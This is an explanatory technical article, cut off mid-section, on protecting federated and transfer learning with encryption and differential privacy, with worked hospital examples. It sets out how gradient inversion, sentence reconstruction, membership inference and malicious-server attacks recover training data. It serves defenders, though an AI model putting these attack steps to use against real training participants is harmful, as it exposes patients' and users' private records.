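# Combining encryption and noise to protect federated and transfer learning from privacy attacks

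## What federated and transfer learning share, and what encryption and noise each protect

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, such as millions of phones or a handful of hospitals, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Transfer learning also shares parameters instead of data. One organisation trains a model on a large dataset, and another continues training it on a smaller one. In both cases the raw records stay where they are, but the parameters are derived from those records and can reveal things about them, so designers add two protections. Encryption hides each party's contribution from whoever combines them, and a measured amount of random noise limits what anyone can infer from the combined result.

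*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) proposed federated learning for phones, which hold photos and typed text that their owners would rather not upload. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses: next-word prediction on Android, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, training on medical records at hospitals and training fraud detectors at banks.

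### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging, runs in rounds. A server holds the current model, w, picks a random subset of the participants (the clients) and sends each of them a copy. Client c holds n_c training examples. It splits them into small batches, and for each batch b it moves the parameters one step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

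Here ℓ measures the model's error on the batch, the gradient ∇ℓ points the way in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the length of the step. After one or more passes over its data the client returns its new parameters, w_c. The server then replaces the shared model with a weighted average,

w ← Σ (n_c / Σn) · w_c

where Σn is the number of examples that all the clients in this round hold together. The next round starts from the result.

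Suppose a small, a medium and a large hospital hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patient records, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If local training raises one parameter by 0.50 at the small hospital, 0.40 at the medium one and 0.20 at the large one, the shared parameter rises by 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.29. A hospital can send either the change or the new value, which carry the same information because everyone knows the parameter's starting value.

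Clients train locally for a long stretch between exchanges to save communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than when every client computed a single gradient per round. This approach requires clients to start from the same parameters. When they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the result was poor, but when both had started from the same parameters, the average did better than either model on the full training set.

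Researchers recognized early on that an update can reveal its sender's data. If a model represents a text only by which words occur in it, the gradient is non-zero exactly at the words the user typed, so anyone who reads the update can identify those words. An update never contains more information than the data it was computed from, and usually contains much less, but the information that remains may still be sensitive.

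### Parameter transfer

In transfer learning, parameters move mostly one way. The holder of a large source dataset trains a model, often called the teacher, and shares its parameters. The recipient copies some or all of the layers into a student model. It can then freeze the copied layers and train only a new final layer on its own target data, or fine-tune the model by continuing to train all the layers. The early layers of an image model, for instance, detect edges and textures that are useful for both X-rays and holiday photos, so the recipient needs far fewer examples than it would to train a model from scratch.

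The source party therefore sends the recipient only a file of parameters, once, before the recipient's training begins. That file depends on the source data, while the finished student model depends on both the source and target data, so publishing the model could expose information about people in either dataset. Using public source data reduces this risk. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), published jointly with the US standards institute NIST, recommends training first on public data and then fine-tuning on private data with noise, because language models trained this way have come close to the accuracy of models trained without noise. The noise added during fine-tuning does not protect people whose data was in the public set.

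Federated and transfer learning overlap. Each round of federated averaging begins with the server sending model parameters to the clients, and in the first round these may well come from a pre-trained model. Federated transfer learning is a separate method for organisations whose datasets have few people and few attributes in common. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, describe it as aligning a model built on one party's data so that it works on another's, and the main protocols they review already encrypt or split the values that the parties exchange.

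### Hiding the contributions

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. The sum is enough for federated averaging, since each client can multiply its update by n_c before sending it and the server can divide the total by Σn. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains the idea using secret sharing among three hospitals. Each hospital splits its contribution into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two. Each hospital then adds up the numbers it holds and sends the subtotal to the server. The three subtotals add up to the true sum, but no single random-looking number reveals a hospital's contribution. Large deployments use more efficient protocols in which random masks cancel out.

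Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a server compute sums, and in some schemes products, of encrypted values without decrypting them. The hospitals encrypt their updates under a shared public key, the server adds the ciphertexts, and the holder of the matching secret key decrypts the total. The key holder could also decrypt a single hospital's update, so it must not collude with the server. Threshold schemes remove this problem by dividing the secret key among the hospitals, which must decrypt together.

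A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it runs. Data arrive encrypted, and the program inside decrypts and processes them without the machine's owner seeing the data or intermediate results. This avoids computationally intensive cryptography, but the participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design.

TEEs have also changed what Google means by federated learning. Its researchers' 2019 definition required raw data to stay with the client. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a definition that requires clients to keep control over their data and over which programs may use it. Google's 2026 system accordingly uploads the training data itself, encrypted, and only TEEs running programs from a public list can decrypt it.

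### Limiting what the result reveals

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a computation that involves chance. Let M be such a computation, and let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

Any output would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. If δ = 0, an observer who starts with even odds that a certain patient is in the data can reach odds of at most e^ε to 1 after seeing the output. That limit is 1.1 to 1 when ε = 0.1 and 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%, when ε = 1. It holds regardless of the observer's computing power or knowledge about the other patients.

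The δ allows for rare failures. It has to be small because a program that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With N records, it would expose about δN people. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a review of work that combines cryptography with DP, therefore gives the usual requirement as δ far below 1/N.

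A differential privacy guarantee can cover one patient's record or a hospital's whole dataset. A hospital's update draws on thousands of patients, so at the same ε, the guarantee for one patient is much weaker than the guarantee for the whole dataset. A reported ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it covers.

To meet the definition, designers usually shrink any update that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how much one person's (or one client's) data can change the output. They then add random noise to the output, scaled to that limit.

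Two properties make the definition usable for training, which uses the same data repeatedly. The first is composition. If several computations on the same data each satisfy (εᵢ, δᵢ)-DP, releasing all their results satisfies DP with the sums of the ε's and the δ's. For example, a hundred rounds at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷ add up to ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Simple addition overstates the privacy loss, and finer accounting methods give smaller totals for the same noise. The second property is immunity to post-processing, which means that further processing of a differentially private output cannot weaken its guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

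*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) shows how composition and post-processing differ in practice. If a model's owner adds noise to each prediction, every query uses some of the privacy budget under composition, and the budget eventually runs out. If the owner instead adds noise once to the model's parameters, later queries use no more of the budget because they are post-processing. Post-processing also applies to transfer learning, so parameters released under differential privacy keep their guarantee for the source data when someone else fine-tunes them, but the target data need separate protection.

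### Inputs and outputs

Even if the three hospitals use a flawless encryption scheme, two of them can together work out the third's update. The server adds ciphertexts and learns nothing, but the hospitals decrypt the average, 0.29, because they need it for the next round. The small and medium hospitals can then subtract their own contributions, 0.05 and 0.12, which leaves 0.12. They know that the large hospital's weight is 0.6, so they divide by it and get that hospital's exact update, 0.20. They can do this for every parameter in the model.

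*A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2026) gives the formal requirement for such protocols, which is that an attacker who controls some of the clients learns nothing about the others beyond what follows from the attacker's own inputs and the output. The large hospital's update follows from these, so the protocol meets this requirement and no one has broken the encryption. With more hospitals, and no two of them conspiring, one hospital can no longer isolate another's update by subtraction, but the average still carries traces of the records behind it, as does the finished model. Attackers have recovered social security numbers from trained language models without seeing an update.

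Noise addresses this problem. If the server adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the average, the two conspirators recover the large hospital's update with an error of about 0.10 / 0.6 = 0.17, nearly the size of the update itself. The small hospital's update of 0.50 is better hidden, because dividing the same noise by the hospital's weight of 0.1 gives an error of 1.0. Whether this is enough depends on the calibration of the noise and the number of rounds. But the server must compute the average before adding noise to it, and if it does so in the ordinary way, it sees the updates 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20 unencrypted. A dishonest operator can keep those numbers, and an intruder can steal them. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* states that differential privacy protects the program's output but gives no protection when someone hacks the server that holds the inputs.

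This arrangement is nevertheless widely used. By 2024 Google had launched more than thirty language models for its Android keyboard with noise added by the server, at values of ε between 0.994 and 13.69. Daly and colleagues state that the guarantees assume the server adds the noise honestly. In the terms used above, the lowest ε limits an observer to odds of 2.7 to 1, and the highest to about 880,000 to 1. The second limit by itself guarantees very little privacy, although both are worst-case limits and real attackers may fall far short of them.

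Regulators call the two kinds of protection input privacy and output privacy. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, separates how a computation runs, and who can watch it, from what function of the data it computes. Both schemes classify the techniques the same way. *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists homomorphic encryption and trusted execution environments as giving no output privacy, differential privacy as giving no input privacy, and federated learning without additions as giving neither.

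Noise can also do encryption's job, but it makes the total less accurate. If every hospital adds enough noise to its own update before sending it, the server never sees anything sensitive and encryption becomes optional, but the noise from all the clients accumulates in the total. For a simple count over n parties, Capano and colleagues give an error that grows with √n, compared with a constant error when a trusted party adds noise once. With a million parties, that is roughly a thousandfold difference. They note that Google's telemetry system, which was built this way, failed to detect a signal common to a million users despite billions of reports. Training a large model requires much more than a count. Encryption is attractive here mainly because it allows the smaller amount of noise that a trusted party would add, without anyone having to trust the server.

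Relying on encryption without noise is harder to justify. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for extracting pathway-level information, uses secure aggregation without differential privacy and runs experiments to find settings that appear safe enough. Averaging over many clients obscures each client's contribution, so this may be reasonable when there are many clients and the output is modest. But the experiments cover only the attacks that were tested, and they don't bound how much other attacks could reveal.

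### The noise inside a ciphertext

Modern homomorphic schemes themselves contain random noise, which invites the thought that encryption might supply differential privacy as a by-product. Ordinarily it does not.

These schemes rest on a problem called learning with errors: recovering a secret from linear equations is easy, but it becomes very hard once each equation contains a small random error. In the simple version that *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (2024) sets out, the ciphertext of a message x is

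c = As + Te + x

with a public matrix A, a secret key s, a small random error e and a fixed multiplier T. The holder of the key subtracts As and is left with Te + x. Say T is 1,000 and x is 290, standing for the hospitals' average of 0.29. If e happens to be 7, the remainder is 7,290; if e is 3, it is 3,290. Either way, the last three digits are 290. The error protected the message in transit, and decryption throws it away.

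An output without randomness cannot satisfy the definition of DP. Suppose the average is 290 with a certain patient and 291 without. The output 290 then has probability 1 with the patient and 0 without, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. Whatever the value of ε, this requires δ to be 1, which gives no protection.

One widely used scheme, CKKS, works with approximate numbers and leaves an error in the decrypted result that is tiny by design. In one of the settings that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues tested, on averages scaled to below 1, the error was at most 2⁻⁴⁵, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, including extra noise added to protect the secret key. The conspiring hospitals would still know the large hospital's update to a dozen decimal places. No one has matched the size of this error to the influence of one patient. The error can also depend on the data. *HE-OFT* (2026), which fine-tunes models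 under encryption, describes it as a function of the secret key and the values used in the computation. That dependence may itself leak information about what the error is supposed to hide.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues are more hopeful, and point out that for a plain average the error does not depend on the updates. This is true of additions and removes one obstacle, but the error would still have to be far larger to hide any individual. Ogilvie (2023), in *Differential Privacy for Free?*, studied the harder case, where the error depends on the data, and called this dependence a critical barrier. She still derived a guarantee of ε ≈ 2 from the encryption noise for one simple model, a ridge regression trained for 50 steps. *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021) describes masks whose errors stay in the sum after the masks are removed and are large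 enough for (ε, δ)-DP. Such a scheme deliberately gives up exact sums, and it needs the same privacy analysis as noise added by hand.

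## Listing who can attack the shared model and what they can learn

Whether the three hospitals need encryption, noise or both depends on who attacks them and from where. A threat model specifies what the attacker sees, what it knows beforehand, what it may do, and what counts as success. For the hospitals, one entry might read: "The server follows the protocol and receives every hospital's update in every round. It has the model and the training settings but no prior information about the patients. The attack succeeds if it reveals whether a given patient's record was in the small hospital's data."

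Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, count an attack as successful only if the exact record was in the client's data. A hospital might also count a near match as a success, since a reconstructed record with one wrong digit can still expose the patient.

### Where an attacker can stand

Without encryption in transit, an eavesdropper on the network can read the model the server sends to clients and the updates they send back, and so learns as much as the server does. Encrypting this traffic leaves only the size and timing of the messages visible.

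An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies what it receives. It knows which client sent each update and has the parameters that client started from, which most reconstructions require. A malicious server can also send out a model whose parameters make the updates reveal more. *TIGER* (2026) notes that clients may detect this if they can audit the model or the protocol.

A client receives the new model every round, though it never sees another client's update. It can subtract the old model from the new one to get the average update, then remove its own contribution to get the average of the others. A colluding group can remove several contributions, as the small and medium hospitals did. Clients also know how many took part in a round, so colluding clients can work out who the remaining honest one is, as Yıldırım and colleagues observe.

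The recipient of a transferred model has all its parameters and unlimited time to study them, but usually doesn't see the training updates. Someone who can only query the finished model sees its predictions, perhaps with confidence scores. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) assumes that such a user also knows the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of clients, but not which client held which record. This user is the weakest attacker on the list, but the public may be able to query the model for years after training ends.

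Yıldırım and colleagues compare what each attacker sees and test their system against the most revealing view. They assume everyone follows the protocol, partly because large, heavily regulated institutions usually run the servers. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital consortium, but a single break-in can make it false.

### The exact leak from a linear layer

Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from an update. In the simplest case it takes one division. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias b, so that y = Wx + b. If L is the training error, the chain rule gives

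∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y) xᵀ and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y

Each row of the weight gradient is therefore the input multiplied by a single number, which is the bias gradient for the corresponding output. Suppose a patient's record is x = (2, −1) and the bias gradient for one output is 0.5. The matching row of the weight gradient is 0.5 × (2, −1) = (1.0, −0.5). The server can divide this row by 0.5 to recover the exact record, (2, −1).

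When a batch contains several patients, their gradients add up. If a second patient with the record (0, 3) has a bias gradient of 0.25, the server receives the row (1.0, 0.25) and the bias gradient 0.75. Dividing the row by the bias gradient now gives (1.33, 0.33), which matches neither patient's record. But many networks follow the linear layer with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If ReLU sets a neuron's output to zero for an example, that example adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. Among a thousand neurons, some are likely to be active for only one example in the batch, and the same division on such a neuron's gradients reveals that example.

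*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that uses these lucky cases to recover more examples. The server runs each candidate through its own copy of the model, tries every label, and accepts the candidate only if the resulting gradient matches the observed one. Mixtures of several examples fail this check. The server then subtracts the accepted examples' contributions from the gradient, which leaves other neurons with a single remaining example, and repeats the process.

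The test network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first and random starting weights. From one gradient, an honest-but-curious server recovered 99.7% of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs, 94.7% of a batch of 128 and 17.5% of a batch of 256. With MNIST's handwritten digits, it recovered only 48.4% of a batch of 64 and 1.7% of a batch of 128. The server recovers unusual examples first because they activate neurons that few others do. In a medical dataset, those examples may well come from the patients who are easiest to identify.

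A malicious server can adjust the biases so that each neuron responds to a suitable number of examples. This raised recovery to 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet photographs, and the server needed no data of its own. An older method adds a linear layer to the front of the network to sort images by a property such as brightness. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with 1,000 sorting bins and recovered 60 or 61 of the 64 images in a batch. Clients can easily spot an extra layer, but they also have to check the parameters, because the bias attack and *ARES* (2026), another attack on large batches, leave the architecture unchanged.

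The chain of divisions requires a fully connected first layer and an update computed from one batch in one step. Most image models start with convolutions, which slide small filters across the picture. Models for tabular data often start with a fully connected layer, and the honest-but-curious attack recovered all 64 examples in a batch from HARUS, a table of smartphone motion readings.

### Reconstructing images by matching gradients

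If division does not work, the attacker can search. It starts from random pixels x̂, computes the gradient that the model would produce for them, compares it with the observed gradient g, and adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer. Formally, it minimises

D(∇L(x̂, ŷ), g) + λR(x̂)

where D measures the distance between the gradients, ŷ is the label, R penalises unnatural images (for example, ones with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels) and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The attacker can usually work out the labels first. Guo and colleagues let each attack make 24,000 adjustments.

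Larger batches make the search harder, because the attacker has more pixels to find and sees only their combined effect. Under simplifying assumptions, Guo and colleagues prove a limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of both the batch size and the number of pixel values. Reconstruction is also harder when the examples in a batch are similar. For a batch of four small photographs, the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions fell from 22.0 decibels when all the labels differed to 14.0 when they were all the same. On this logarithmic scale, those values correspond to typical pixel errors of 8% and 20% of the brightness range.

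Gradients also reveal less about individual examples once the model is trained, because different examples then produce similar gradients. *CENSOR* (2025), which tested five inversion attacks, reports that the danger is mostly in the first few passes over the training data.

Federated averaging adds another obstacle, since a client takes many local steps before it reports. If it takes T steps of size η, the server can compute

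w₀ − w_T = η [∇L(w₀) + ∇L(w₁) + … + ∇L(w_{T−1})]

but it sees only the first and last parameters, w₀ and w_T. An attacker who treats the sum as one gradient at w₀ is trying to match the wrong thing, and the mismatch grows with T. Guo and colleagues ran an established attack from 2020 against clients that had trained for one to five local passes. It never exceeded 15.2 decibels, even when the server knew all the training settings, and they concluded that federated averaging can itself resist this kind of attack.

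That conclusion now looks too strong. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, draw a curve from w₀ to w_T as a guess at the client's path, average the candidate's gradient over seven points on it, and adjust the curve and the images together. On small colour photographs the results were:

| Local steps | 2020 attack | Path attack |
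|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0 dB (pixel error about 18%) | 26.5 dB (about 5%) |
| 250 | 12.3 dB (about 24%) | 23.2 dB (about 7%) |

More steps help the client, but the pictures were still recoverable after 250 steps. The attacked networks were small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

Modern image models are much harder to attack. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested an honest-but-curious server under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per batch, known labels and no dropout (a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network). Of five current architectures trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T allowed the server to reconstruct an image with recognisable coarse structure. Reconstructions from two others showed traces of colour, and those from the remaining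 two were almost entirely noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack under normal training. Minor design choices could decide the outcome, though. A version of the ResNet-18 network leaked images when it normalised values before each convolution, but resisted the attack when it did so afterwards.

These negative results do not cover malicious servers or attackers who have already learned what the clients' images tend to look like. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier attack using such knowledge reconstructed full-size images from vision transformers. They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the project ended without an extension. That model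 used tabular data, so the failed attacks on photographs do not resolve the authority's concern, and the recovered HARUS batch lends the concern some support.

### Rebuilding sentences from an average

Text is harder than images to recover by gradually adjusting a guess, because there is nothing halfway between two words, whereas a photograph with every pixel slightly off is still recognisable. However, the gradient often shows which words the text contains, as it does for simpler text models. If a language model has separate input and output tables, with a row for each token (a word or part of a word), only the input rows of tokens in the training text receive a gradient. The attacker then has to put the tokens in order.

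Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues showed in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (November 2026) that a fellow client can do this from the average alone. The attacker follows the protocol while the clients jointly fine-tune a language model. It subtracts its own gradient from the average and identifies the tokens in what remains. It then builds sentences one token at a time, keeping the most promising partial sentences. It scores each possible next token by combining the token's probability under the language model with how well the token fits the gradient of the output table. It computes the gradient of each finished sentence and accepts the sentence only if several of its tokens appear in the average at a consistent strength. It then subtracts the accepted sentences' gradients and starts again.

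In one test, four other clients each held 32 sentences from film reviews, cut to at most 16 tokens, and trained the small open model Pythia-160M. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and accepted no false ones. The first pass found 51, and subtraction exposed the other 49. Earlier attacks struggle once the number of tokens in the average exceeds the length of the model's vector for each token, which is 768 in Pythia-160M. With up to four times that many tokens, the new attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences, while three earlier attacks recovered none exactly in any setting. Runs on 64 sentences took 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

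Recovery fell to between 41% and 43% when 512 sentences were averaged, and approached zero as more were added. The attack also accepted some incorrect sentences, and its precision on longer extracts from emails fell to 80% at 64 tokens and 67% at 96. The full attack relies on a layer design that many language models lack. A reduced version accepted 57 sentences from GPT-2, of which 38 were exact, and 32 from the larger Mistral-7B, of which 7 were exact.

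In the main experiments each client sent a single gradient, but recovery did not change in 20 further settings that varied the number of local steps and the learning rate. Clipping the gradients without adding noise did not affect recovery either. Every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced exact recovery to zero, although they did not adapt the attack to noise. Hiding the individual updates from the server would not have helped, because the attacker uses only the average that every client receives.

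### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. If everyone in the data has a certain disease, an attacker who correctly identifies a person's record as included learns that the person has the disease.

Most methods work because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on. The attacker can compare a record's error with a threshold, or train "shadow models" on similar data, knowing which records each one saw, to learn how a model's output differs for members. Participants in federated learning can also follow a record through the training rounds. *United We Defend* (2026) evaluates seven attacks that do this, including one in which the server uses the other clients' updates to estimate how a record looks when the target client does not hold it.

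Attackers' success rates vary widely with what they can see. In *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026), three standard attacks on a model fine-tuned without noise were right at most 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Deng and colleagues studied attacks by a server that sees a client's own gradient, and success rates were close to 100% in most of their tests on four language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

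Deng and colleagues use the linear-layer leak to test whether a candidate record was in the batch. The rows of a weight gradient are combinations of the inputs, so every row lies in the space that those inputs span. In the one-patient example, this space is the line through (2, −1). The candidate record (2, −1) lies on the line. For the candidate (1, 1), the nearest point on the line is (0.4, −0.2), which leaves a gap of (0.6, 1.2), so this record was not in the batch. For text, Deng and colleagues pass the candidate through the model up to the linear layer and measure the same gap for the resulting internal vector. They need one round of gradients and no shadow models. The test stops working when the batch contains enough different inputs to span the whole space, because every candidate then lies in that space.

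### Property inference and model inversion

Property inference tries to learn a trait of a whole dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who belong to a minority. The trait may be unrelated to the model's task. The attacker uses its own data to build some datasets with the trait and some without, and computes a model or an update from each. It then trains a classifier to tell which models or updates came from datasets with the trait, and applies that classifier to the model or update under attack.

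In model inversion, an attacker looks for inputs that fit a model's known output. If the attacker knows a patient's age, weight and predicted drug dose, it can try each possible genotype and keep the one that yields that dose. Hallaji and colleagues report that such attacks on decision trees have revealed people's survey answers without false positives. For an image classifier, the attacker adjusts a picture until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. The result is typical of the class and need not resemble any training image. This is a serious leak if the class consists of images of one person's face, but a typical pneumonia X-ray reveals little about any one patient.

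According to Hallaji and colleagues, the older inversion methods fail on complex deep networks, and generative adversarial networks do much better. These pair a network that generates samples with one that scores how realistic they are. An attacker who takes part in training can use them to generate realistic samples of another client's data, and can also submit updates that cause honest clients to reveal more in later rounds.

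### Leakage in transfer learning

The recipient of a teacher model can use membership inference to test whether a person's data was in the source data. A user of the student model can try the same attack on the source data or the target data, although the student never trained directly on the source data.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic measurements in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Information Leakage in Deep Transfer Learning*. Their attacker owns the target data, follows the protocol and tries to learn about the source data. They scored attacks by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

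When the source party gave the other party a finished model, trained on about 248,000 product reviews, membership inference scored 0.50 after 10 passes over the data, 0.74 after 20 and 0.67 after 30, so longer training increased the leak at first, but not steadily. In another form of transfer, the two parties exchange hidden features, the internal vectors their models compute for each record, to make the models' representations similar. From these features the attacker inferred a person's sex with a score of 0.78 and race with 0.59, even though Chen and colleagues had removed both columns from the census data. When the parties instead trained shared layers together and exchanged updates from batches of eight records, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.55. The attack on sex was 91.4% accurate in these batches, but always answering "no" might have done as well, because the same share of batches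 in the larger of their two sets (4,444 of 4,862) lacked the trait.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker leak to averaging over the batch, but their attacker only trained a classifier on the gradients and never tried to reconstruct the records. Later attacks on federated fine-tuning do try to reconstruct training data. They often target low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pre-trained model and trains small additional matrices, so clients send far fewer numbers. In *MineGrad* (2026), the server used LoRA gradients to recover the tokens of training texts, including a complete news headline, and the attack still worked with very small matrices. Guo and colleagues reconstructed small images from LoRA gradients but could not reconstruct full-size ones. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks the LoRA updates of clients that hold 16 small images each and take up to eight local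 steps. Its strongest method, which relies on an image generator, improved as the number of local steps grew.

### Which protection works against which attacker

In the table below, "encryption" means any method that hides individual updates, and "noise" means enough noise to give differential privacy. Property inference has its own row because differential privacy usually limits the influence of a single record, so an attacker can still detect a trait that thousands of records share. A guarantee that covers a client's whole dataset limits what anyone can learn about that client's traits, but not what they can learn about traits common to all the clients.

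| Attacker | Protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Encryption stops it | It sees only messages in transit |
| Honest-but-curious server | Both are needed | Encryption hides the updates; noise limits what their sum and the model reveal |
| Malicious server | Both are needed, with checks on what it sends | It can design a model that makes updates more revealing |
| Fellow client | Noise limits it | It receives the average unencrypted |
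| Colluding clients | Noise limits them | They can subtract their own updates from the average |
| Recipient of a transferred model | Noise limits it | It holds the parameters; the noise must enter before the transfer |
| User who can only query the model | Noise limits it | Predictions depend on the training data |
| Anyone with the finished model who seeks a trait common to all the data | Neither helps | The trait does not depend on any one record or client |

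## Hiding each participant's update from the server

Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates, so clients can hide their individual updates from the server. They can add random masks that cancel in the sum, or encrypt their updates so that the server adds numbers it cannot read. Someone still learns the sum, and a malicious server can sometimes make that sum contain only one client's data.

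### Masks that cancel

Suppose the small, medium and large hospitals want to add their values, 5, 7 and 9. They work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of a result and writing −11 as 89. Each pair shares a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask: 30 for the small and medium hospitals, 45 for the small and large, and 12 for the medium and large. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

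| Hospital | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | + 30 + 45 | 80 |
| Medium | 7 | − 30 + 12 | 89 |
| Large | 9 | − 45 − 12 | 52 |

The server computes 80 + 89 + 52 = 221 and keeps 21, which is the correct sum.

The server can learn nothing about the 5 from the 80 alone, because every value from 0 to 99 was equally likely to produce it. With ordinary addition, a hospital that added two masks of at most 99 each and sent 205 would reveal that its value was at least 7. The modulus also has to be larger than any possible total, because with a modulus of 100, a total of 121 would come out as 21.

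Real updates contain positive and negative fractions. Each client scales them by a fixed factor, rounds them to whole numbers, and uses the upper half of the range for negative values, so that 97 stands for −3 when working modulo 100. If 1,000 clients each send 16-bit numbers, the total stays below 2²⁶, so the clients can work modulo 2²⁶. They repeat the masking for every parameter in the model.

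Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) described the standard protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. It is designed to work for phones that cannot contact each other directly, so every message passes through the server, including the messages two phones use to agree on a mask. The phones agree on the mask by Diffie–Hellman key agreement. In a toy version, everyone knows the modulus 23 and the base 5. The small hospital picks the secret 7 and publishes 5⁷, which is 17 modulo 23. The medium hospital picks the secret 3 and publishes 5³, which is 10 modulo 23. The small hospital raises 10 to the power 7, the medium one raises 17 to the power 3, and both get 14 modulo 23. The server receives 17 and 10, but to find 14 it would have to work out one of the secret exponents, which is easy with a modulus of 23 but infeasible with the much larger moduli used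 in practice. Most deployments use a version based on elliptic curves, which needs shorter keys.

Both hospitals then feed the shared number into a pseudorandom generator, which produces one mask for each parameter. Each pair therefore exchanges only two short keys, even if the model has a million parameters.

A malicious server could replace the public keys it relays with its own, agree on a mask with each hospital separately, and then remove the masks. Preventing this requires keys signed by someone other than the server.

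### Clients that drop out

If the large hospital loses its connection after the pairs have agreed on their masks, the server receives only 80 and 89. These add up to 69 modulo 100, but the two remaining participants' unmasked values add up to 12. The extra 57 is the sum of two masks, 45 and 12, which the large hospital's masked value would have cancelled.

To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into shares at the start of the round and sends one to each of the other clients, encrypted so that the server cannot read it while relaying it. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. With a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each client receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but a single point is consistent with every possible height. A higher threshold t requires a curve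 that takes t points to determine. When the large hospital drops out, the other clients send the server their shares of its key. The server rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 45 and 12, and subtracts their sum, 57, from 69 to get 12.

This repair creates a new danger if the large hospital was only slow, because its 52 may arrive after the server has rebuilt the hospital's key. The server could then add back the 57 and get 109, which is 9 modulo 100, the hospital's exact value. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every client add a personal mask and share that mask's seed too. If the large hospital's personal mask is 20, it sends 72, and the same calculation yields 29 instead of 9. At the end of the round, the remaining clients reveal the personal seeds of clients whose updates arrived and the key shares of clients who dropped out, but never both for the same client.

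A malicious server can tell half of the clients that the large hospital has dropped out and the other half that it is still there, and so collect both kinds of share. A high enough threshold prevents this. Suppose c of the n clients collude with the server. The colluders hand over both kinds of share and the honest clients only one, so the server gets n + c shares. It needs 2t, so the threshold t must exceed (n + c)/2. With 100 clients and 20 colluders, t must be at least 61, and the round fails if more than 39 clients drop out. Alternatively, clients can sign the list of survivors and compare signatures before they reveal any shares.

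### Adding encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption needs no masks between pairs of clients. Each client converts its update to integers and packs many of them into one plaintext before encrypting it.

The Paillier scheme shows how someone can add numbers without seeing them. Its public key is N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt m, a client picks a random r and computes

c = (1 + N)^m · r^N mod N²

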